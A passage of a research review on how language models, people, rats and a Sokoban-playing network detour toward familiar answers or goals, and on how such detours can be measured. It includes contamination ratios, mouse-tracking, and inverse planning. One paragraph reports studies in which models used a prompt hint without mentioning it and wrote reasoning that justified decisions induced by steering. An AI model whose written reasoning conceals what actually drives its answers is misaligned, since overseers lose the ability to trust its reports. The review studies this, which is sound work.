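where $r_i$ is the embedding of paragraph $i$, $r_{\text{orig}}$ that of the familiar solution and $r_{\text{mod}}$ that of the correct one. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ.

Suppose a model writes five paragraphs about the infertile rabbits, with these similarities:

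| Paragraph | Similarity to familiar solution | Similarity to correct solution | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls Fibonacci's puzzle | 0.80 | 0.55 | yes |
| Starts adding up monthly births | 0.78 | 0.50 | yes |
| Rereads "permanently infertile" | 0.52 | 0.74 | no |
| Concludes that there are no births | 0.45 | 0.81 | no |
| Answers "one pair" | 0.40 | 0.85 | no |

The ratio is 2/5, or 40%, and the model has made a late correction. The same paragraphs in reverse order would give the same ratio, but the model would have started with the right answer and drifted to the wrong method. Like path efficiency, the ratio doesn't show when the detour happened.

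Jang and colleagues found that accuracy changed little until contamination reached about 40%, then fell sharply. Models could therefore spend a good deal of their reasoning near the familiar solution and still answer correctly. But the drop beyond 40% partly reflects how contamination is measured, because a model that follows the familiar solution to the end writes more contaminated paragraphs. When reasoning models answered wrongly, contamination rose as they reasoned, while models without long reasoning showed no consistent pattern.

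### Noticing a condition and using it

A model may give the familiar answer because it missed the changed condition or because it noticed the condition but didn't use it. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether any of them resembled a step in the correct solution. If one did, they counted the model as having noticed the condition. The table compares models with and without long reasoning on the puzzles and on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

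| Model, without → with long reasoning | Noticed, puzzles | Correct if noticed, puzzles | Noticed, AIME | Correct if noticed, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84 → 96% | 74 → 38% | 91 → 77% | 45 → 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86 → 97% | 74 → 38% | 86 → 82% | 46 → 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80 → 97% | 66 → 52% | 78 → 81% | 55 → 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 94% | 70 → 69% | 84 → 90% | 59 → 50% |
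| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 → 80% | 80 → 66% | 80 → 73% | 58 → 57% |

Long reasoning had no consistent effect on whether models noticed the condition. When they did notice it, accuracy was lower with long reasoning in every row, though some of the differences are tiny. Looking only at those attempts could distort the comparison, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy over all puzzle attempts also fell, from 68% to 37%.

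An experiment that cut the reasoning short is better evidence of a detour than the contamination ratio, because it changes the path itself. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%. On the original problems, the same limit lowered accuracy from 73% to 29%. So on some altered problems, the model was more likely to give the right answer early on, and further reasoning led it away from it. But OpenAI's o4-mini did better with more reasoning effort, improving from 27% to 39% on altered problems from MATH500, another competition set.

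*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) calls the pull toward a familiar solution "inertia of direction". It distinguishes this from "inertia of motion", in which a model keeps checking an answer it has already found. Inertia of motion is closer to hesitation than to a detour, but both make the reasoning longer.

A model that returns to the familiar problem may be guessing what the user meant rather than acting out of habit. Some models suspected a typing error or a bad translation, which a near copy of a famous problem may well contain. A mouse likewise goes to the old site because it can't know that the platform has moved. Hints that the question contained no errors and that the model should follow it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. Mistaken guesses about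 what the user meant therefore probably explain some of the failures, but not most.

The mathematics scores also need caution because the test set contains errors. One of the six sample problems in the paper asks for solutions of

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2,$$

and its reference answer includes $x=-1$, where the denominator is zero. Another asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc-def)/(ghi)$, where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The reference answer is 1/36, but $(1\cdot5\cdot6 - 2\cdot3\cdot4)/(7\cdot8\cdot9)$ is 1/84. A third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist, since the sum can get as close as one likes to the stated value without reaching it. A stronger solver is more likely to find the right answer and be marked down for it, so such errors could make reasoning models look worse than they are. The puzzles are safer evidence because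 their answers are simple.

### How far written reasoning is a path

A paragraph's position between two solutions depends on how one measures similarity, unlike an agent's position in a maze. Embeddings reflect vocabulary and topic as well as method, and the two solutions to an altered problem usually share many words. The contamination ratio also counts a paragraph with similarities of 0.71 and 0.70 to the two solutions the same as one with 0.90 and 0.30.

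Considering a familiar solution is also different from pursuing it, just as looking down the wrong corridor in a maze is different from entering it. A paragraph that explains why the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, will contain many of the words in the Hanoi solution. The ratio might flag that paragraph as contaminated, even though a careful solver could well write it.

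Some turns in a model's written reasoning are easier to interpret. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that the solver must find a different quantity. In one example, the model calculates the correct answer, $100-101=-1$. It then objects that a number of feet can't be negative and changes its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. It justifies the change with the false equation $100-|-1|=20$, which suggests that the 20 came from memory. Models gave the original answer more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones, as one would expect if they had seen more of the older problems in training.

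Even a clear change of direction in a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often use a model's activations from before it wrote any reasoning to predict whether it would call an outside tool. Altering the model's activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

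Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model's answer becomes fixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, they found that models often move from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. A paragraph about Fibonacci numbers after that point might look like a detour but be unable to change the answer.

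But the text isn't always a performance. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step to ask for their answer, and found that the right one was rarely available early and emerged gradually. The difficulty of the question may explain much of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could identify the final answer early on easy questions, but their accuracy rose more gradually on hard science questions. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, a probe correctly predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. This is consistent with the model partly working out its move as it writes.

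This is a problem for ReasoningTrap because many of its puzzles are very easy once the model accepts the changed condition. On those puzzles, the text may reveal least about how the model reached its answer.

Asking the model for an answer after every paragraph would trace its path better. The familiar and correct answers to each altered problem are known, so researchers could record how often the model gives each one at each point and tell late corrections from lapses. The interruptions may change what the model does next, but the measure would depend on its answers rather than its vocabulary.

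### Altered problems in 2026

ReasoningTrap dates from May 2025 and tested models well behind those of late 2026. The newer studies suggest that models are still strongly drawn to familiar answers when they respond without long reasoning. But these studies use different problems, so they don't show directly how current models would do on ReasoningTrap's test.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine models 30 riddles and a twin of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the twin, he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough. Without extended reasoning, the models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the twins. People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the twins.

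The study also has evidence about where the pull comes from. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether the model could continue the text almost word for word. Models that had memorized a riddle were more likely to solve it but less likely to solve its twin. This is only a correlation, but it links the default to particular remembered texts, and nobody has shown such a link for GPT-OSS-20B and its key.

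A model can score lower on an altered problem without being drawn to the old answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models solved classic probability paradoxes almost perfectly but did over 20% worse on average when new wording disguised the problems. Most of the disguised problems kept the original probabilistic structure, so the models may have done worse only because they could no longer rely on a remembered solution. A changed version of the Monty Hall problem is a better test of attraction because the correct answer is the reverse of the famous one.

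Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, studied physics problems in which a changed condition makes the usual formula invalid. For example, assuming that warming rises in a straight line with carbon dioxide, based on the effect of a small increase, gives a warming effect of 5.35 watts per square meter for a doubling, instead of 3.71. With long reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash was 27.6 points less accurate on the altered problems than on the original versions. It judged the usual formula invalid in 32% of the altered problems. Its wrong answers matched that formula about equally often whether it had judged the formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%).

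This failure resembles the one in ReasoningTrap, where models identified a condition but didn't use it, except that here the model often seems to have lacked an alternative to the usual formula. On 17 kinds of problem, supplying the correct formula raised its accuracy from 23% to 97%. If the model could already produce the correct formula but used the usual one instead, a warning should have helped a good deal. Across the smaller open models in the study, a warning recovered at most 8.4 points.

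Long reasoning greatly improved the frontier models' scores on 46 altered physics textbook problems. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 56.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.3%. With it, the frontier models scored 97 to 99%. In 2025, by contrast, long reasoning had made models worse at altered puzzles. Better models probably explain part of this difference, but the tasks also differ. The physics problems require a less familiar formula, which a model may recall or derive if it has time, whereas many ReasoningTrap puzzles become trivial when altered, so models do better if they stop early. Even in the physics study, long reasoning did not consistently narrow the gap for the smaller open models.

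More recent models also rarely fail on simple questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in autumn 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people, and the five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. A language model classified 8% of the wrong answers as solving the familiar version of a problem or accepting a false premise, which is roughly 440 of almost 59,000 attempts, or less than 1%. Many of the questions have no familiar version, so this isn't an error rate for altered problems. More reasoning helped here too. Gemini 4 Carbon got 55.1% of the groups of four related mathematics and symbol questions right on all 16 tries at low effort, and 97.5% at high effort.

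A model that scores 98% may still begin with the usual formula and correct itself later. None of these 2026 studies tracks intermediate answers on the altered problems, so models may still take detours in their reasoning even though most of the errors are gone.

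## Pauses and late corrections in people and in a puzzle-playing agent

Longer reasoning sometimes led language models away from a right answer. By contrast, people who have practiced one response and must then give another fall back on the old one mostly when they have to hurry. An experimenter can therefore find a learned default that never appears in someone's unhurried behavior by controlling how long they have to prepare.

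### A habit that shows only under time pressure

*The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment that found such a hidden habit. Twenty-two people learned two sets of four unfamiliar symbols, with one of four keys to press for each symbol. They practiced one set for 4,000 trials over four days and the other only until they answered reliably. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols in each set and let people learn the new arrangement at their own pace. People needed an average of 44 trials to reach the same standard of accuracy after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice. The difference was well within chance, so this measure showed no habit from the long practice.

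The next test controlled preparation time. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 ms to prepare, people could only guess. With 300 to 600 ms, those with four days of practice often made the habitual error of pressing the old key for a swapped symbol, and with more time they increasingly pressed the new one. In the first 300 ms after accurate responses became possible, habitual errors were 25 percentage points more common after long practice than after minimal practice. The gap fell to 7 points in the next 300 ms, and these errors were still slightly more common after long practice even when people had 900 ms or more.

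The researchers' explanation is that a symbol triggers the preparation of the old response but doesn't start the movement. The new response takes longer to prepare and replaces the old one when it is ready. Let $F_A(t)$ be the probability that the old response is ready by time $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the probability that the new one is. If people guess among the four keys when neither is ready, then

$$P(\text{old key} \mid t) = \big[1-F_B(t)\big]\Big[F_A(t) + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1-F_A(t)\big)\Big].$$

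Suppose the old response is ready after 400 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 60 ms, and the new one after 550 ms, with a standard deviation of 100 ms. Both times are normally distributed.

| Time to prepare | Presses old key | Presses new key |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 28% | 24% |
| 450 ms | 71% | 20% |
| 600 ms | 31% | 69% |
| 800 ms | 1% | 99% |

Someone who normally answers after 800 ms will almost never press the old key, although the habit prepares that response on every trial.

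A second group of 14 people practiced for 20 days and made even more habitual errors under time pressure than the first group. Their old response had become faster, but their new response was not reliably slower to prepare than the first group's. In the example above, having the old response ready 50 ms sooner raises the peak rate of old-key presses from 72% to 82%, with no change in the new response. How often people make a default response therefore depends on its speed as well as on how hard it is to override.

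Time pressure does not reveal every habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared the swapped-key test with outcome devaluation, in which a reward loses its value and people should stop responding for it. With more preparation time, habitual responses became rarer in the swapped-key test but more common in the devaluation test, possibly because the correct behavior in the devaluation test is to do nothing, which is also what people do when they have no time to press. A habit's influence can also vary within one person. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had 600 ms to respond, and the habit's influence grew as they repeated a sequence of actions. At least half of them also adjusted that influence according to whether the habit agreed with the current goal.

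### Curved paths and misleading averages

A key press captures the response that is ready at one moment, whereas the path of a moving hand can reveal a change from one response to another. Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005), in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, asked 42 students to click on one of two pictures in the upper corners of a screen. Half a second after the pictures appeared, a recorded voice named one of them. The mouse traveled 30.4 cm on average when the names began alike, as "candle" and "candy" do, and 26.7 cm when they were dissimilar, as "candle" and "jacket" are. The average path also bent more toward the wrong picture when the names were similar. Spivey and colleagues concluded that both words were partly active in the mind at once and continuously influenced the hand.

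The usual measure of such a bend is maximum deviation. Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, define it as the largest perpendicular distance between the path and a straight line from its start to its end, with a positive sign on the side of the rejected option. For a start $s$, an end $e$ and a point $p$ on the path, that distance is

$$D(p) = \frac{\lvert (e-s)\times(p-s)\rvert}{\lVert e-s\rVert}.$$

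A large deviation can occur without attraction to the rejected option. Most of the students had begun moving straight up the screen before the voice spoke. If two words sound alike at first, a student needs longer to tell them apart and so moves farther up before turning. Suppose the correct picture is 9 cm to the left of the start and 12 cm above it. A hand that goes up 4 cm and then straight to the picture has a maximum deviation of 2.4 cm. If it goes up 6 cm first, the deviation is 3.6 cm, though the hand has never moved sideways toward the wrong picture.

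The students' average path fits this explanation, since it went farther up the middle of the screen before turning when the names were similar. Spivey and colleagues attributed this to two nearly equal pulls. *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks* (van der Wel, Eder and colleagues, 2009) disputes that interpretation. *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?* (Spivey, Dale and colleagues) replies.

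Averaging can also produce a curve that nobody's hand followed. With the pictures 9 cm to either side, suppose that eight of ten movements go straight to the correct one. The other two go straight to the wrong picture, turn sharply, and cross to the correct one. All ten move at a steady speed, and the researcher rescales them to the same duration, as Spivey and colleagues did. The deviations in centimeters are then:

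| Share of movement completed | Each straight path | Each turning path | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 0 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average path is a gentle arc. If a harder task causes three movements in ten to include a turn instead of two, the average at the halfway point rises to 4.0 cm, as if the wrong picture had attracted every hand more strongly.

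Spivey and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked whether their paths fell into two groups. For large samples, the bimodality coefficient they used is

$$b = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis} + 3},$$

where kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. Values above 0.555 suggest more than one group. The coefficient was 0.381 for similar names and 0.366 for dissimilar ones.

This test can easily miss a small group of turns. If 10% of paths came from a group shifted by 2.5 standard deviations from the rest, with the same spread, the skewness would be 0.58, the kurtosis 0.66 and the coefficient only 0.36. The observed skewness and kurtosis with similar names were 0.66 and 0.76. The distribution had almost the same shape with dissimilar names, which is evidence against a separate group of turns in the similar condition, unless both conditions had one. The researchers also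 excluded trials in which students first clicked the wrong picture, which were 8.9% of trials with similar names and 2.5% with dissimilar names. Students generally reported correcting these errors by quickly clicking the other picture, so the exclusion removed some of the clearest detours.

Sorting individual paths avoids the averaging problem, as Wulff, Haslbeck and colleagues argued earlier in *Mouse tracking*. In the 2025 study, Wulff and colleagues analyzed data from 60 people who used a mouse to assign animals to categories. Some animals were typical of their category, while others, such as the whale, looked like members of the wrong one. The researchers matched the mouse path of each correct response to the nearest of five standard shapes.

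| Type of path | Movement | Typical animals | Atypical animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | goes directly to the correct category | 68% | 52% |
| Curved | bends slightly toward the wrong category | 16% | 12% |
| Continuous change of mind | bends strongly toward the wrong category | 7% | 12% |
| Discrete change of mind | goes to the wrong category, then crosses over | 7% | 18% |
| Double change of mind | starts toward the correct category, switches to the wrong one, then returns | 2% | 8% |

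Curved paths became less common and discrete changes of mind more than doubled, whereas a slightly stronger pull on every movement should mainly have turned straight paths into curved ones. Wulff and colleagues take this as evidence that thought influences movement at intervals rather than continuously. However, the method forces every path into one of five types, and *A Mouse Tracking Study of the Perception of English Affricate Onsets* notes that this scheme still lacks empirical support.

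A perfectly straight path doesn't rule out competition. People who wait longer before they start moving tend to move in straighter lines, probably because they have already made their choice. The key-press experiment had the same problem, since an unhurried response showed no sign of the habit it had replaced.

### Changes of mind in mid-movement

People may reverse a movement partway even when neither option is a habit and no new information appears. In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009), three people watched a cloud of moving dots, judged whether the overall motion was left or right, and moved a handle to a target on that side. The two directions were equally likely, and the dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position. In some trials, participants started toward one target and ended at the other. Most of these changes corrected a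 wrong first choice.

The explanation is the delay between seeing something and acting on it. In this task, sensory and motor delays added up to 300–400 ms, so the last dots a person saw arrived too late to affect the first choice, but the brain could still process them while the hand was moving. Resulaj and colleagues tested this using the random fluctuations in the dots' motion. When people changed their minds, the motion just before the hand left tended to favor the final choice, more so than in other trials. This is evidence against the change being a simple slip of the hand or the result of reconsidering information the brain had already used.

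In their model, evidence for left or right accumulates until it reaches a bound at $+B$ or $-B$, which determines the first choice. Accumulation then continues. If the total moves back by an amount $\Delta B$ before a deadline, the hand changes course. The fitted values of $\Delta B$ lay between $B$ and $2B$, so the total had to do more than return to zero: it had to favor the other side. If the evidence has a variance of 1 per second and an average drift $\mu$ toward the correct answer, the first choice is correct with probability

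$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu B}}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $B = 0.6$, the model's first choice is correct 77% of the time. If $\Delta B = 0.8$ and 0.35 seconds of evidence remain to be processed, the model reverses 35% of the wrong first choices but only 7% of the correct ones, which raises final accuracy to about 80%. Wrong choices are more likely to change because the remaining evidence usually favors the correct one.

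A late correction can therefore come from a hasty first choice, without any learned default. Robot arms can recover from a wrong first grasp without leftover evidence because they receive new camera images as they move.

The definition of a turn also matters. Resulaj and colleagues counted a turn only if the hand's path enclosed more than 0.1 cm² on the wrong side. In a control test with unmistakable motion, they found only two turns in 400 trials, both obvious lapses, so ordinary wobbles rarely crossed the threshold. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* used a similar task but put a virtual wedge in front of the starting position. Every movement had to pass to its left or right, which made the first choice easy to identify.

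Later work supports continued accumulation but suggests it isn't the only cause. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients changed their minds in 9.64% of trials, and a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the decision could predict when the turns began. But Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found changes of mind even when no new evidence followed the first decision (*Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*). Most came after slow initial responses, which suggests a different mechanism.

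### A puzzle-playing agent that walks in circles

An artificial agent can delay because it hasn't finished planning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that carries information from one move to the next and runs three rounds of internal computation per move. Near the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching any boxes.

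The agent loses 0.1 points for each move and earns 10 points for finishing a level. Ignoring the other rewards, circling for four steps increases its expected score if the extra time raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

To test whether the network was circling to gain time, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it thinking steps, in which it received the same image repeatedly and its chosen moves had no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. The researchers also waited until the network was about to circle, then replaced the circle's moves with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves, which suggests that the movement itself had made little difference in those levels.

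The network's internal plan also improved while it circled. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the plan from the network's activations, then scored how well it matched the moves that followed. The match averaged 51% at the start of a circle, against 68% at similar times in other episodes. It improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 elsewhere. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, the networks replaced many circling steps with waiting, but the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed about the same.

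A minority of circles seem to be accidental, and the network also circles until time runs out when it detects that a level has become unsolvable. The researchers excluded circles after the last box placement from the comparison with waiting. A hesitation count based only on the path would not distinguish circles made during planning from those made after the network detects that a level is unsolvable.

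The early circles show no sign of a rival goal. Every level has the same objective, and the layouts vary, so no single square is a habitual goal location. The circles also return to their starting point instead of leading toward another destination. The benefit of extra computation doesn't by itself show whether the agent has a rival goal, because extra preparation time also eliminated most old-key presses in people. The two cases differ in what happens when time is short. People pressed the particular key they had practiced, while the network placed its first box about four moves too early on levels that it could solve only with six thinking steps, when it ran without those steps. This bias toward quick progress still serves the commanded goal of getting boxes onto targets.

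Two papers explain what the extra computation does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the plan improved in all of the network's layers while the agent was forced to stay still for five steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to groups of activations that record which way a box will move from each square. The network extends possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. Stronger route segments also suppress conflicting ones.

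Blocking these activations from carrying information between moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the remaining channels cut it by 10.5%, so the stored routes matter far more. The competition in the network is therefore between routes to the same goal. An outside observer could mistake the resulting delay for a conflict between a command and an old destination.

### Rats that stop hesitating

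Rats often pause at a fork and turn their heads back and forth between the options, a behavior psychologists call vicarious trial and error. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes Edward Tolman's early experiment, in which rats had to learn that a black door led to a reward and a white one to an empty room. The rats turned their heads more often as they began to learn, then less often once their performance was stable.

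The same thing happens when a rat has to find a reward that moves. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that rats with an intact hippocampus made more of these head movements before they located the reward than on later trials. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (Hasz and Redish, 2018), rats made two choices per trial. The head movements declined at the first choice point as the rats repeated a choice. They didn't decline at the second, and increased there only after an unexpected transition in the task. The original abstract mistakenly reported an increase at the first choice point, which Hasz and Redish corrected in their *Corrigendum*.

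Brain recordings suggest that the pauses involve looking ahead. While a rat stands at the fork, hippocampal cells that normally respond to places farther along an arm may fire in sequence, as if the rat were already moving down the arm. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) describe how these sequences appear early in learning and soon vanish. They interpret the change as a shift from deliberation to habit.

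A lack of hesitation can therefore be a sign of a default. A rat that has run into the left arm for many trials may still enter it without pausing after the reward has moved to the right, while a rat that overrides the habit may stop and look both ways before going right. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports a similar pattern in people, who paused longer and turned farther when they acted against their own preferences, for example by skipping an offer they valued highly. Researchers who used hesitation to measure a default's strength could rate the rat that overrode its habit as more habitual than the one that followed it.

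But a path can also be fast and direct because the choice is easy or because the route to the correct goal is well learned. As in the water maze, a rat's first run to the old place may reflect an outdated belief, so a run there without a pause is more informative once the rat has found the reward in the new arm.

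## Inferring from a path which goal produced it

Most detours, like most direct paths, fit several explanations. Inverse planning compares these explanations numerically. An observer calculates how probable the agent's moves would be under each possible goal, then uses those probabilities to infer how probable each goal is.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that an agent usually picks actions that are good for its goal. For actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ taken in states $s_1,\dots,s_T$, Bayes' rule gives

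$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g), \qquad \pi(a \mid s,g) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}.$$

$P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the agent moves. $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the expected cost of getting to $g$ if the agent starts with action $a$, so shorter routes score higher. The parameter $\beta$ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ the agent moves at random, and at high values it almost never leaves the shortest route.

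With one fixed goal, every detour has to count as noise. A second version lets the goal change with probability $\gamma$ after each action. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give the rule for updating the current goal's probability step by step:

$$P(g_t \mid s_{1:t+1}) \propto \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t)\sum_{g_{t-1}} P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\,P(g_{t-1} \mid s_{1:t}).$$

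A low $\gamma$ gives old and new steps nearly equal weight, while a high one makes the latest steps dominate.

In the 2009 experiments, people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through simple mazes. Sixteen people rated its likely goal as it moved, and another sixteen saw a longer path and rated its likely goal at an earlier point on that path. A third group of 23 saw complete routes and predicted the route from a new starting place. The table gives each version's correlation with the average judgments.

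| Version | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can switch | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the last step counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-step rule did nearly as well as the switching version because, on most paths, the latest step and the whole path suggest the same goal. An exception was when the alien walked around a wall instead of taking a shortcut to goal B through a gap in it. Its next steps fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A almost twice as likely. When the alien then turned toward B, people changed their minds at once, whereas the fixed-goal version still gave A the higher probability.

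These correlations measure agreement with people, who can be wrong about goals. The aliens were dots on paths the researchers designed, so the experiments can't show how often the method would find a trained agent's real goal.

### Noise or a switch in the corridor

Take the corridor agent that starts at 0, walks 3 steps east toward its old goal at $+6$, then 8 steps west to the commanded goal at $-5$. Each step costs 1, and a step the wrong way also has to be undone, so it costs 2 more than a step the right way. The probability of a step toward the current goal is therefore

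$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}},$$

which is 0.88 for $\beta = 1$, leaving 0.12 for a step away from it.

If the agent pursued the command throughout, three of its steps were mistakes, and the path has probability $0.12^3 \times 0.88^8 \approx 0.0006$. If it pursued the default for three steps and then switched, all 11 steps were good. With $\gamma = 0.05$, it also had to switch once and keep its goal at the other nine opportunities, which gives $0.88^{11} \times 0.05 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.0077$. The path is about 12 times as likely if the agent switched.

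For $n$ stray steps in a path of $T$ steps, the ratio is

$$R = e^{2\beta n}\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)^{T-2}.$$

An agent that takes one stray step east and then six west has $R = 0.29$, so noise is about 3.5 times as likely as a switch. With two stray steps, a switch is only 1.9 times as likely as noise. These figures compare a switch with noise in an agent whose goal can't change. If the noisy agent could have switched goals but happened not to, $R$ for three stray steps rises from 13 to 21.

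Other values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can reverse the conclusion. In this table, numbers above 1 favor a switch and numbers below 1 favor noise.

| Noise | 3 stray, $\gamma=0.01$ | 3 stray, $\gamma=0.05$ | 3 stray, $\gamma=0.25$ | 1 stray, $\gamma=0.01$ | 1 stray, $\gamma=0.05$ | 1 stray, $\gamma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| $\beta=1$ | 3.7 | 13 | 7.6 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
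| $\beta=2$ | 1,487 | 5,129 | 3,055 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Noise affects the inference far more than the switching rate $\gamma$ does. For the longer detour, raising $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.25 even makes a single switch a less likely explanation, because an agent that switches goals so often would probably have switched again during the walk west.

People's judgments do not narrow down the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ much. In the 2007 analysis, the switching version's correlation with online judgments (those made along the way) stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 while $\beta$ ranged from 0.25 to 4 and $\gamma$ from 0.10 to 0.67. In the 2009 paper, the best fits were $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ for online judgments but $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.65$ for judgments made afterwards, even though the paths were much the same.

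It is better to estimate $\beta$ from the agent's own error rate in trials where the command and the default coincide. If 12% of steps in those trials are errors, $\beta$ is about 1, and if 2% are, it is about 2. But one value may not fit all mazes. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's moves became less accurate as mazes got larger and had more walls, and generally as the goal got farther away, so the control trials need similar layouts and distances. The limit on episode length also matters. In their main tests, they stopped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. In the corridor, that limit would allow the one-step detour but end the three-step one before the agent succeeded.

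The calculation also treats mistakes as independent. A robot arm that commits to several movements at a time can take three stray steps because of one bad prediction. Counting these steps as three separate mistakes would greatly exaggerate the evidence for a switch.

The ratio of 13 also assumes that the agent is as likely to start with the default goal as with the commanded one. This overstates the chance of starting with the default when the command is in the agent's input from the start. If only one episode in ten begins with the default, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

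### Two constant pulls

Perhaps the agent never switched, and both goals influenced every step. Suppose it adds the two values together with fixed weights:

$$Q(s,a) = w_g\,Q_g(s,a) + w_h\,Q_h(s,a).$$

Between $-5$ and $+6$, a step toward one goal is a step away from the other. The advantage of going west is then $2(w_g - w_h)$, and the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues only the command, with noise parameter $\beta(w_g - w_h)$. With $\beta = 1$ and weights of 1 and 0.5, it steps west 73% of the time. Walks between the two goals, however many are observed, could not distinguish this agent from a noisier one with a single goal, but adding the side passage to the north could.

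The two pulls can also produce the same path as a switch. With these weights, the probability of 3 steps east and then 8 west is about 0.0016 under the two pulls, compared with 0.0078 under the switch. This factor of five is weak evidence for the switch, especially since we chose the switch to fit the path.

Repeated episodes would help distinguish constant pulls from a switch between goals. If the pulls are constant, a given set of steps is equally likely in any order that doesn't reach the goal early, so the eastward steps should be scattered along the walk. If the agent switches from default to command, they should come mostly at the beginning.

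The corridor agent also moves east from squares 0, 1 and 2 on the way out and west from them on the way back. An agent that always makes the same move from the same square can't do that, however its goals combine. Reversing direction this way requires randomness, memory or a changed input. In an open room the path doesn't have to cross itself, so two constant pulls can bend it without any of these. A gripper might pass close to the bowl it was trained on, where the bowl's pull is strong, and then continue to the plate. If researchers recorded only a few positions, this would look just like a change of goal.

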